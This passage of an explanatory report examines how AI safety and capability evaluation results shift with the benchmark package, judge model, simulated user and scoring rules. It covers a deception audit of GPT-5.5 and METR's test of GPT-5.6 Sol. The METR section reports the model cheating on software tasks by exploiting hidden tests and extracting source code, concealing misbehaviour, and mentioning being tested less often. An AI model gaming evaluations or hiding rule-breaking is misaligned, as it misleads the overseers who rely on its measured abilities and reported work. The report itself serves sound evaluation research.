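
Much of the difference probably comes from what the packages score. For TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. Inspect labels the options with letters and compares the letters' probabilities. HELM joins the question and the options into one text and ranks the options within it. The packages also format the conversation differently. Li and colleagues could not measure how much each difference contributed without rewriting the test definitions inside the packages.

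The three TruthfulQA scores therefore measure partly different things, and none of them is the one correct score. An auditor can't reproduce a score from the description "TruthfulQA, greedy decoding, no examples" alone. The description also needs the package, its version and the exact name of the task within it.

The comparison included only one model, so it can't show whether the packages would rank models differently. An auditor checking a ranking should run all the models in one package, then repeat the full comparison in another.

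### Compression and model size

The three models date from 2024, and Li and colleagues compressed them to about 4 bits per parameter to run them on consumer hardware. To check the effect of compression, they reran the narrowest configuration set with uncompressed models. The median score changed by 1.7 points, and the order of the models stayed the same in 17 of 18 cases. But Yi's score on XSTest with the bare question and probability scoring fell from 70.5% to 49.8%.

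They then tested larger versions of two of the models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B, in the same four configurations. The gap between each model's best and worst scores changed as follows, in points:

| Test | Qwen, 7B to 32B | Yi, 9B to 34B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 to 63.1 | 21.7 to 27.5 |
| BBQ | 44.5 to 46.2 | 41.1 to 44.2 |
| ToxiGen | 21.7 to 3.7 | 10.2 to 4.2 |
| XSTest | 34.6 to 6.8 | 13.9 to 2.0 |

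The larger models were much steadier than the small ones on ToxiGen and XSTest, but not on TruthfulQA or BBQ. The small models ranked in all six possible orders on XSTest, but that result in particular may not carry over to larger models.

Li and colleagues chose the configurations by hand rather than sampling them at random from the settings that evaluators use. A rate of 47.9% therefore doesn't mean that a published TruthfulQA ranking has a 47.9% chance of being wrong.

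### Reversals among newer models

The strongest evidence that a similar problem affects leading models comes from Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open ones, so the comparison changes both the format and the scoring rule. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion, the share of answers that resisted the user was:

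| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points in one format and trailed it by 15 in the other. DeepSeek and Mistral also changed places, while Llama came last both times. There were only 70 sycophancy questions, each asked in two ways per format, so either lead alone could be partly due to chance, but the 30-point swing is harder to explain that way. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, to build most of the test software, and he calls for an independent team to repeat the work.

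Rewording alone seems to affect results less. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 200 stereotyped statements. The models changed their answer on 10.5% of the statements across three equivalent wordings, compared with 6.3% when one wording was repeated three times. More than half of the apparent effect of wording was therefore noise, and the ranking of the models was mostly stable. But when the same statements were presented in four different task formats, 9 of the 28 pairs of models reversed order.

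Changing the grading instructions can also reorder models, though mainly those with similar scores. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same responses using 12 versions of the instructions. It judged 13.3% to 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the version, but DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model every time.

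Thirteen of the 15 pairs in Zhang's published scores have a reversal rate of zero by Li and colleagues' formula. Of the other two pairs, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reverse in 2 of the 12 versions, and Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reverse in 1. But a rate of zero is weak evidence that a pair's order is stable. GPT-4.1 did better than Kimi K2.5 with 11 versions and tied with it on the other, so their rate is zero. Yet when Zhang repeatedly drew new samples from the 400 requests, the order of these two models depended on the judge's instructions in 56% of the samples.

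Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, also found that rankings were more stable at the extremes than in the middle, this time among 13 open models. They took the prompts from five safety tests and graded the same responses with all five tests' methods. For one set of prompts, the share of responses graded unsafe was 97% with one method and about 12% with another. They left the first method out of the rankings because it graded nearly everything unsafe. With the other four, Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models with their refusal behaviour deliberately removed always ranked among the four least safe. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places.

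When models in the middle of a ranking have similar scores, small changes in score can move them many places. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test of 15 models on German public-sector tasks, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by only 14% of the gap between the best and worst models, yet some models moved as many as seven places. Even if a rerun reverses several pairs in the middle of a safety ranking, the safest model may well still rank above the least safe one.

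Gan and colleagues also tested how an auditor should use a fixed number of model calls. They compared audits of 200 responses per model with the average over all 360 templates that gave a comparable answer. Audits that used one template for all 200 statements differed from that average by 10.6 points and put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order. Audits that drew 200 random combinations of template and statement differed from it by 1.9 points and misordered 4.8% of pairs.

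## A deception audit that changes with the judge and the standard of evidence

ASSERT is a Microsoft program that turns a written description of a behaviour into a test for it. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) used it to test GPT-5.5 for deception in conversation. In their first run, 82% of the conversations passed. They then changed one part of the test at a time, and some changes raised this compliance rate above 90%.

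Microsoft built the program and ran the study, so this was not an outside audit. But the tested models came from other companies, and Microsoft (2026) made the code public in June, so an outside auditor could run the same study.

### From a concern to a percentage

The test has six stages:

1. The researchers define the behaviour. Here, deception is a statement that could affect the user's decision and that either contradicts the facts supplied with the scenario or claims more certainty or evidence than those facts support. Misleading omissions count too.
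2. They turn the definition into a rubric. This one has ten criteria: six kinds of deception, such as claiming to have run code that never ran, and four kinds of honest behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty when the facts are unclear.
3. A language model writes the scenarios. Grok 4.3, made by xAI, wrote five for each combination of the six kinds of deception and four situations (in one, the user starts from a false premise), which makes 6 × 4 × 5 = 120.
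4. A simulated user, again Grok 4.3, acts out each scenario with GPT-5.5 in a six-turn conversation.
5. A judge model, here GPT-5.5 itself, grades each transcript on every criterion that applies. A transcript fails if it fails any one of them.
6. The program reports the share of transcripts that pass.

A language model also drafts the definition and the rubric, which the researchers then edit. They left intent out of the definition because a transcript can't show what a model meant to do, so an honest mistake can count as deception. The grading form in *DecepEval* (2026), a test of AI agents, instead records ordinary errors separately and lets the judge answer that there is too little evidence of strategic deception. Deception rates from the two tests are therefore not comparable.

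The compliance rate also depends on the rule that a transcript fails overall if it fails any one criterion. If a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a flawless transcript on each of ten criteria, and these errors are independent, the transcript has an 18% chance of failing overall, the same as GPT-5.5's failure rate in the first run. Real errors are probably not independent, and not every criterion applies to every transcript, but a longer rubric can lower the compliance rate without any change in the model.

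A specification file records the choices for every stage, and each stage saves its output. Another party can therefore change one stage and reuse the work that came before it:

| What the auditor changes | What runs again | What the auditor reuses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, or standard of evidence | Grading | Definition, scenarios, transcripts |
| Simulated user, or tested model | Conversations and grading | Definition, scenarios |
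| Definition of deception | Everything | Nothing |

The public code, responsibleai's *ASSERT*, works with more than 100 model endpoints. But an outsider needs the saved files as well as the specification to reuse a stage, because a language model would write different scenarios the second time.

### What moved the rate

| What changed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first run) | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 graded the same transcripts five more times | 81–83% |
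| Three new sets of conversations from the same scenarios | 82–87% |
| GPT-5.5 played the user | above 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 graded the same transcripts | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 graded the same transcripts | 95% |
| Looser standard of evidence | about 80% |
| Stricter standard of evidence | above 90% |

Fogliato and colleagues take the spread of 82% to 87% as their noise floor. When a change affects only the grading, the transcripts stay the same, so the 2-point range from repeated grading is a better comparison. By either measure, switching to Opus 4.7 or to the looser standard hardly changed the total, while the other three changes had a real effect.

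Under the looser standard, the judge fails a transcript on any plausible evidence of deception and decides borderline cases against the model. Under the stricter one, it needs direct, unambiguous evidence and gives the model the benefit of the doubt. An auditor looking for problems to investigate would reasonably choose the looser standard, but one about to accuse a company's model of deceiving people would want the stricter one.

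*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also found that the choice of judge matters a great deal. It compared ten reasoning models as judges under several prompts and rating scales. When the judges marked answers right or wrong, their accuracy seldom changed much, but switching the judge model changed their leniency by up to 56 points.

Fogliato and colleagues ran similar checks on three other behaviours and found that not every safety test is this sensitive. In a test of how GPT-5.5 responds to people in crisis, changing how the simulated user brought up the subject moved the rate by more than 30 points. But when they tested whether the model infers sensitive facts about people, none of the changes they plotted moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points.

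### The simulated user

The higher rate with GPT-5.5 as the user is hard to interpret, because the tested model may have behaved better in those conversations or the simulated user may have given it fewer chances to deceive. To support a claim that a model rarely deceives people, an auditor should try several simulated users and give the most weight to results from those that press the model hardest.

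Simulated users can also give misleading results in tests of ordinary tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people in the United States do 18 of the tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate had been 60%. Part of the rise from zero to 31% is a selection effect, because an agent will tend to score higher on any rerun of tasks chosen because it failed all five attempts.

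A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate users more realistically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found little link between capability and realism outside OpenAI's GPT models. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did. Reading the conversations may not reveal a simulator's bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested simulated users that favoured certain agents and found that this could substantially change the agents' scores and ranks while barely affecting the results of automatic checks of the conversations.

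### Nearly equal totals, different transcripts

As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed 82% and 80% of the same 120 transcripts. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Opus 4.7 passes | Opus 4.7 fails |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5 passes** | 84 | 14 |
| **GPT-5.5 fails** | 12 | 10 |

At least one judge failed 36 transcripts, but both failed only 10 of them. The judges disagreed on the other 26. One failed 12 of these and the other failed 14, which is why their totals are close. A developer who read the failed transcripts to decide what to fix would read a very different set depending on the judge.

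The two judges agreed on 78% of the transcripts, which sounds high. But both pass most transcripts, so they would agree on 69% even if they picked their failures at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.783-0.690}{1-0.690} \approx 0.30.$$

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

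Some of the 26 disagreements may be noise. GPT-5.5's total barely changed when it graded the transcripts again, but individual grades can change even when the total doesn't, so an auditor should first compare a judge's repeated grades for each transcript. Noise probably doesn't explain all the disagreements, because Opus 4.7 more often failed the model for mild concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often failed it for literal factual errors.

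The ten-part rubric doesn't explain the disagreement either. When each judge instead gave one overall verdict per transcript, both passed 84% of the transcripts but still disagreed on 20 of them.

### Three models and three judges

Fogliato and colleagues also ran the 120 scenarios on Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, and had all three models grade all the transcripts. The compliance rates were:

| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus 4.7 tested | Grok 4.3 tested |
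|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

Each judge gives a different ranking. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 18 points when GPT-5.5 is the judge and trails it by 17 when Opus 4.7 is the judge. Both gaps are more than three standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. Grok's ranking of the models is much weaker evidence, because Grok failed only 11 of the 360 transcripts. But all three judges score Opus 4.7 above Grok 4.3, though Grok does so by only 2 points.

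Rankings also depended on the judge when they could be compared with human votes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models regrade 4,000 contests between pairs of chatbots. The correlation between a judge's ranking of the nine systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Conclusions that two cheap judges from different companies agreed on were right more often than a single judge's conclusions, but mainly because the second judge filtered out the mistakes of one particularly bad judge.

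### Do judges favour their own family?

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each put themselves first, but a judge may rank its own model first either out of favouritism or because that model is better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations by holding the tested model fixed and checking whether a judge from its own family scores it higher than other judges do. In the paper's comparison of four families of open-weight models, the difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for others almost entirely reflected the quality of the answers. When the tested model was held fixed, judges from all four families still favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

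An auditor of the deception results also has to allow for Grok's leniency towards every model. If we adjust the nine scores for each tested model's average and each judge's average, the three scores that models gave themselves are 10 to 12 points higher than expected, and the other six are all lower than expected. The figure for Grok may be an artefact, since a judge that passes nearly everything has no room to favour anyone.

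Current models show the same tendency elsewhere. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight favored their own answers, by 0.3 places for the smaller Qwen model and 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. The physicians' review is incomplete, so the results show how the judges differ but not which is right.

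Judges can favor their own output even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), the judges had to say whether programs passed specific tests, which the researchers could check by running the code. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program it had written as one written by an unrelated model. This may be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but the ratio stayed above 7 in most groups of similarly hard cases. In a separate experiment on following instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

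Judges may favor text from their own model family more because the writing is familiar than because of the name attached to it. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and that adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged lists of story requirements chosen from a shared pool, so the lists carried no writing style. The preference disappeared when the judges weren't told where each list came from.

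*Lies We Can See* (2026) provides a counterexample involving deception. A Qwen judge agreed less with human graders on games played by the same model than on games played by GPT-4.1-mini, although the Qwen games may have been harder to grade.

### Different judges or different definitions?

Fogliato and colleagues treat their alternative settings as different ways to measure one fixed concept of deception. That is reasonable for repeated grading. But a new simulated user produces different conversations, and a new standard of evidence changes how sure the judge must be before it fails a conversation. Results from two settings can therefore differ and both be correct, because they measure slightly different things.

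The judges are harder to classify. If two judges shared a concept of deception and differed only in strictness, the stricter one would fail nearly everything the lenient one failed, and more. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical answers, found a pattern close to this. GPT-5.4-nano marked 1,147 answers unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 marked safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. The disagreements between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 instead split 12 to 14, which suggests that the two judges were partly applying different definitions of deception, even though they had the same written one.

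A more detailed definition might bring judges closer to agreement, but they don't always follow the definition they get. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges seldom changed their verdicts when the stated definition of safety differed from the one they already tended to apply.

Judges agree much more when they only have to compare an answer with a fixed reference. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests whether models recognise physical dangers, replacing the judge changed no score by more than 1.5 points. An auditor can use a fixed reference for questions about deception that have a checkable answer, such as whether the model ran the code, but not for whether an omission was misleading.

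Human graders can help with the rest. They should apply the written definition to the transcripts without seeing the judges' verdicts. If they agree with one another but a judge disagrees with them, the judge is probably misapplying the definition. If the graders also disagree with one another, the definition doesn't settle the case, and the auditor should revise it or report the rate under each reading.

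Human agreement about deception varies. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software work, two researchers gave the same label to 90–92% of responses. In *DECOR* (2026), the kappa between two experts was 0.93 for responses about the economy but only 0.55 for those about education.

### Correcting a judge with human grades

Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* reports that, across more than ten behaviours, the tool's judges typically agreed with people 80–90% of the time, while people agreed with one another about 90% of the time. These rates are encouraging, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 agreed 78% of the time with a kappa of only 0.30, so raw agreement isn't enough to show that a judge finds the right failures. The deception study itself reports no human grades for its transcripts.

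One remedy is to test judges before using them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) accepted a judge only if its kappa with human labels was at least 0.70 and people rejected no more than 15% of the cases it flagged as lying. The judge had to meet both conditions again on 30 items that people labelled after the researchers had finalized the grading prompt.

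Another is to estimate a judge's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. Let $\hat p$ be the share of transcripts that the judge passes, $q_1$ the share of truly compliant transcripts that it passes, and $q_0$ the share of truly deceptive ones that it fails. The corrected compliance rate is

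$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose, using invented error rates, that human grades showed GPT-5.5 passes 90% of compliant transcripts and fails 70% of deceptive ones, while Grok passes 99% and fails 31%. Correcting for these errors would change the pass rate under GPT-5.5 from 82% to 0.52/0.60, or 87%, and the rate under Grok from 95% to 0.26/0.30, also 87%. The 13-point gap between the judges would come entirely from their errors.

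A judge's error rates may differ between the models it grades, and correcting every model's score with the same rates can then make a comparison worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

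The correction also adds uncertainty. In the invented example, even with human grades for 100 compliant and 100 deceptive transcripts, each corrected rate would have a standard error of about 7 points. If people instead graded all 120 of GPT-5.5's transcripts, the standard error would be about 3 points. For a test this small, an auditor should probably skip the correction and have people grade every transcript. The correction saves work when there are thousands of transcripts.

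## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of runs, three estimates

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release. The model cheated on some of them, so METR had to decide how to score those attempts. In its account of the evaluation, METR (2026) gave three estimates of the model's "50% time horizon", all from the same runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
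|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none published |

The hours are human working time. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about a day and a half of work. If cheating counts as success, it has the same chance on a task that takes nearly seven working weeks.

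### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR measures how hard its tasks are by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses an expert's estimate.

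The model then attempts each task several times, normally six, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because $p = 1/2$ when $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A model with $h = 4$ hours and $\beta = 1$ has a predicted success rate of 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

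METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. According to its March 2026 note on statistical methods (METR, 2026), it weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate the fit.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, which is usually several times shorter than the time a person takes. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

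### What counts as cheating

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR's staff, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts. Several people then review the flagged attempts and settle the scores. Any cheating that nobody notices counts as an honest success in all three estimates, which matters because METR also observed the model concealing misbehaviour.

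METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR did not publish the rate.

### Three attempts that multiply an estimate by nine

An invented example shows how a few attempts can move the horizon so far. A model makes ten attempts at one-hour tasks and succeeds in eight. It also makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, four honest failures and three cases of cheating. With only two task lengths, the fitted curve passes exactly through both success rates:

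| Treatment of the three cases | Success on 16-hour tasks | Fitted $\beta$ | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10 | 0.81 | 5.6 hours |
| Discarded | 3 of 7 | 0.60 | 9.9 hours |
| Success | 6 of 10 | 0.35 | 50 hours |

If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds less than half the time on the 16-hour tasks, so the curve crosses 50% between the two task lengths tested. If cheating counts as success, the model is above 50% at both lengths, so the crossing point is an extrapolation to tasks three times as long as any in the test.

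The curve is also flatter in the last row, so a small change in the results can greatly change the extrapolated horizon. One more success on the 16-hour tasks, making 7 out of 10, would raise the horizon from 50 hours to about 1,250. Two more would make the success rates at both lengths equal, and the curve would never fall to 50%.

METR's real test has more task lengths, but it also has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, only five take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30 hours. At six attempts per task, that is about 30 attempts in the range that matters most for a model this strong. After METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data for several informative long tasks.

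This also explains the upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the results with replacement and refitting the curve each time. Each resample draws task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts. Some samples will contain few of the remaining failures on long tasks, and the curve fitted to them is probably almost flat.

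### Why METR endorsed none of the numbers

Two of the estimates, 71 hours and 270 hours, are far longer than the longest task in the suite. Since May 2026, METR's public tracker has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which applies to both.

The 11.3-hour estimate is within range, and it comes from a rule that METR had settled before this test. But its interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts only for chance variation in which tasks and attempts were sampled, not for the choice of how to score cheating, and both alternative estimates fall outside it. Someone who saw only this estimate and its interval would think the measurement much more certain than it was.

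How cheating was scored also affected the estimate far more than the other analysis choices METR has examined. In the March note, METR tried about a dozen ways to fit the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, and the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24.

Surprisingly, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR replaced its results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. A steep curve makes failure on very easy tasks almost impossible, so the model's few failures there had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on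 the public tasks.

Even without a dispute about cheating, estimates near the top of the suite are imprecise. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes this imprecision to a shortage of very long tasks and to human completion times that are more often guesses for those tasks.

### The same choice for GPT-5.4

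METR's two estimates for GPT-5.4 a few months earlier, about 13 hours and about 6, differed because of the same choice. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives the lower estimate as 5.7 hours, so the two differ by a factor of 2.3. Both are below 16 hours.

The gap was so much wider for GPT-5.6 Sol probably because METR detected more cheating and because the newer model's results without cheating were already closer to the top of the suite, where each extra success raises the estimate more.

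The rule also affects how much progress OpenAI appears to have made between the two models. The horizon doubled from 5.7 to 11.3 hours under the standard rule, but rose more than twentyfold when cheating counted as success.

How METR counts cheating could also change a model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the standard estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The 270-hour estimate, which counts cheating as success, would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6, but that comparison would be fair only if METR counted any cheating by Opus 4.6 the same way.

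### Which rule for which claim?

Someone deciding whether to give the model real work wants to know how long a task it can finish acceptably. METR's standard rule suits this question best of the three, because a customer who asks for working software gets nothing useful from a program that merely passes the tests. The rule may be too harsh, though, if the customer's task offers no loophole and the model would then do the work properly.

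A different claim is about what the model could do without cheating. A run in which it cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting such runs as successes assumes it always could have, and counting them as failures assumes it never could, so the two resulting estimates are the limits of the possible range. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that range is 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, even before accounting for sampling error.

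Discarding the attempts that involved cheating also relies on an assumption that the model would have succeeded in them about as often as in its honest attempts at similar tasks. This overestimates the ability of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, and may underestimate that of one that takes a shortcut whenever it finds one, even on tasks it could easily solve. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. A full METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, but the auditor would need to repeat only those tasks.

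The evaluation was also relevant to a safety claim that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and so did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. For this claim, a low estimate is less cautious than a high one, because the danger is in underestimating the model. METR accepted the claim based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but the scores came from the developer, and a trend is weak evidence about a model that might be an exception to it.

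A claim about how often the model breaks rules should rest on the share of attempts that involved cheating, preferably broken down by task, rather than on any of the three horizons. OpenAI published a figure of this general kind from more ordinary work. According to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees. The rate was higher than for GPT-5.5. It can't be compared directly with the rate of cheating on METR's tasks, because OpenAI counted a different set of actions in different work.

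METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less of this misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer is less reassured, noting that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. This could mean that the model noticed less or that it didn't mention what it noticed. An auditor who measures a lower cheating rate in the next model will likewise have difficulty telling whether it cheats less or hides its cheating better.

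### Prompts that may invite cheating

METR says the cheating rate can also depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks. It did not report testing this for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is plausible. OpenAI attributes the model's overstepping partly to "interpreting user instructions too permissively", so the model may take more shortcuts when a task doesn't forbid them.

A task's wording also affects what counts as cheating, because METR's definition includes strategies that the task disallows. If an auditor adds "do not read the test files" to a task, the model may read them less often, but doing so now clearly breaks a rule. These two effects push the measured cheating rate in opposite directions.

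To separate ability from rule-breaking, an auditor could run the same long tasks with the original wording and with an explicit list of forbidden strategies. Suppose these are the results of 100 attempts with each (the numbers are invented):

| | Original wording | Explicit prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 30 | 50 |
| Cheating | 30 | 5 |
| Honest failure | 40 | 45 |

Cheating fell by 25 attempts and honest successes rose by 20. The model could apparently solve most of the tasks it had been cheating on, so the standard rule would have underestimated its honest ability. If honest failures had risen by 20 instead, the standard rule would have been about right. In either case, the auditor should check whether the cheating stopped or only became harder to detect, for example by having people read a sample of the supposedly honest successes.

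METR tries each new model on a small development set and then picks a harness for it, such as ReAct or OpenAI's Codex. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated the most of the public models it tested with ReAct, but the order might be different with another harness.

### What OpenAI gave METR, and what it could veto

For this evaluation, OpenAI provided:

- the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its safeguards, both through an API
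- the model's raw chain of thought, the text of its reasoning before it answers
- a guide to setting up the Codex harness
- updated answers to questions from an earlier METR pilot study of risk

The chain of thought is particularly useful for judging cheating, because it may show whether the model knew that it was exploiting a loophole.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. Both sides informally understood that this review was for confidential information, not for conclusions about safety, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

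### The measure after November 2026

The suite had been running out of difficult tasks for some time. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, the version used for GPT-5.6 Sol, in January, it acknowledged that the suite had few tasks the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five selected tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

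On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), with a title describing capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". It includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. The update adds tasks much longer than those in the original suite and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

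Longer tasks help with the extrapolation problem, because the curve for a strong model can again cross 50% at a length that METR has tested. They don't settle how to score cheating. Open-ended work that people grade has no hidden tests to extract, but the grading is less certain. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

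Two outside analyses from the autumn examined the human task times used to calculate the horizons. One of them, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, found that counting failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a plausible systematic error in the recorded times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged.

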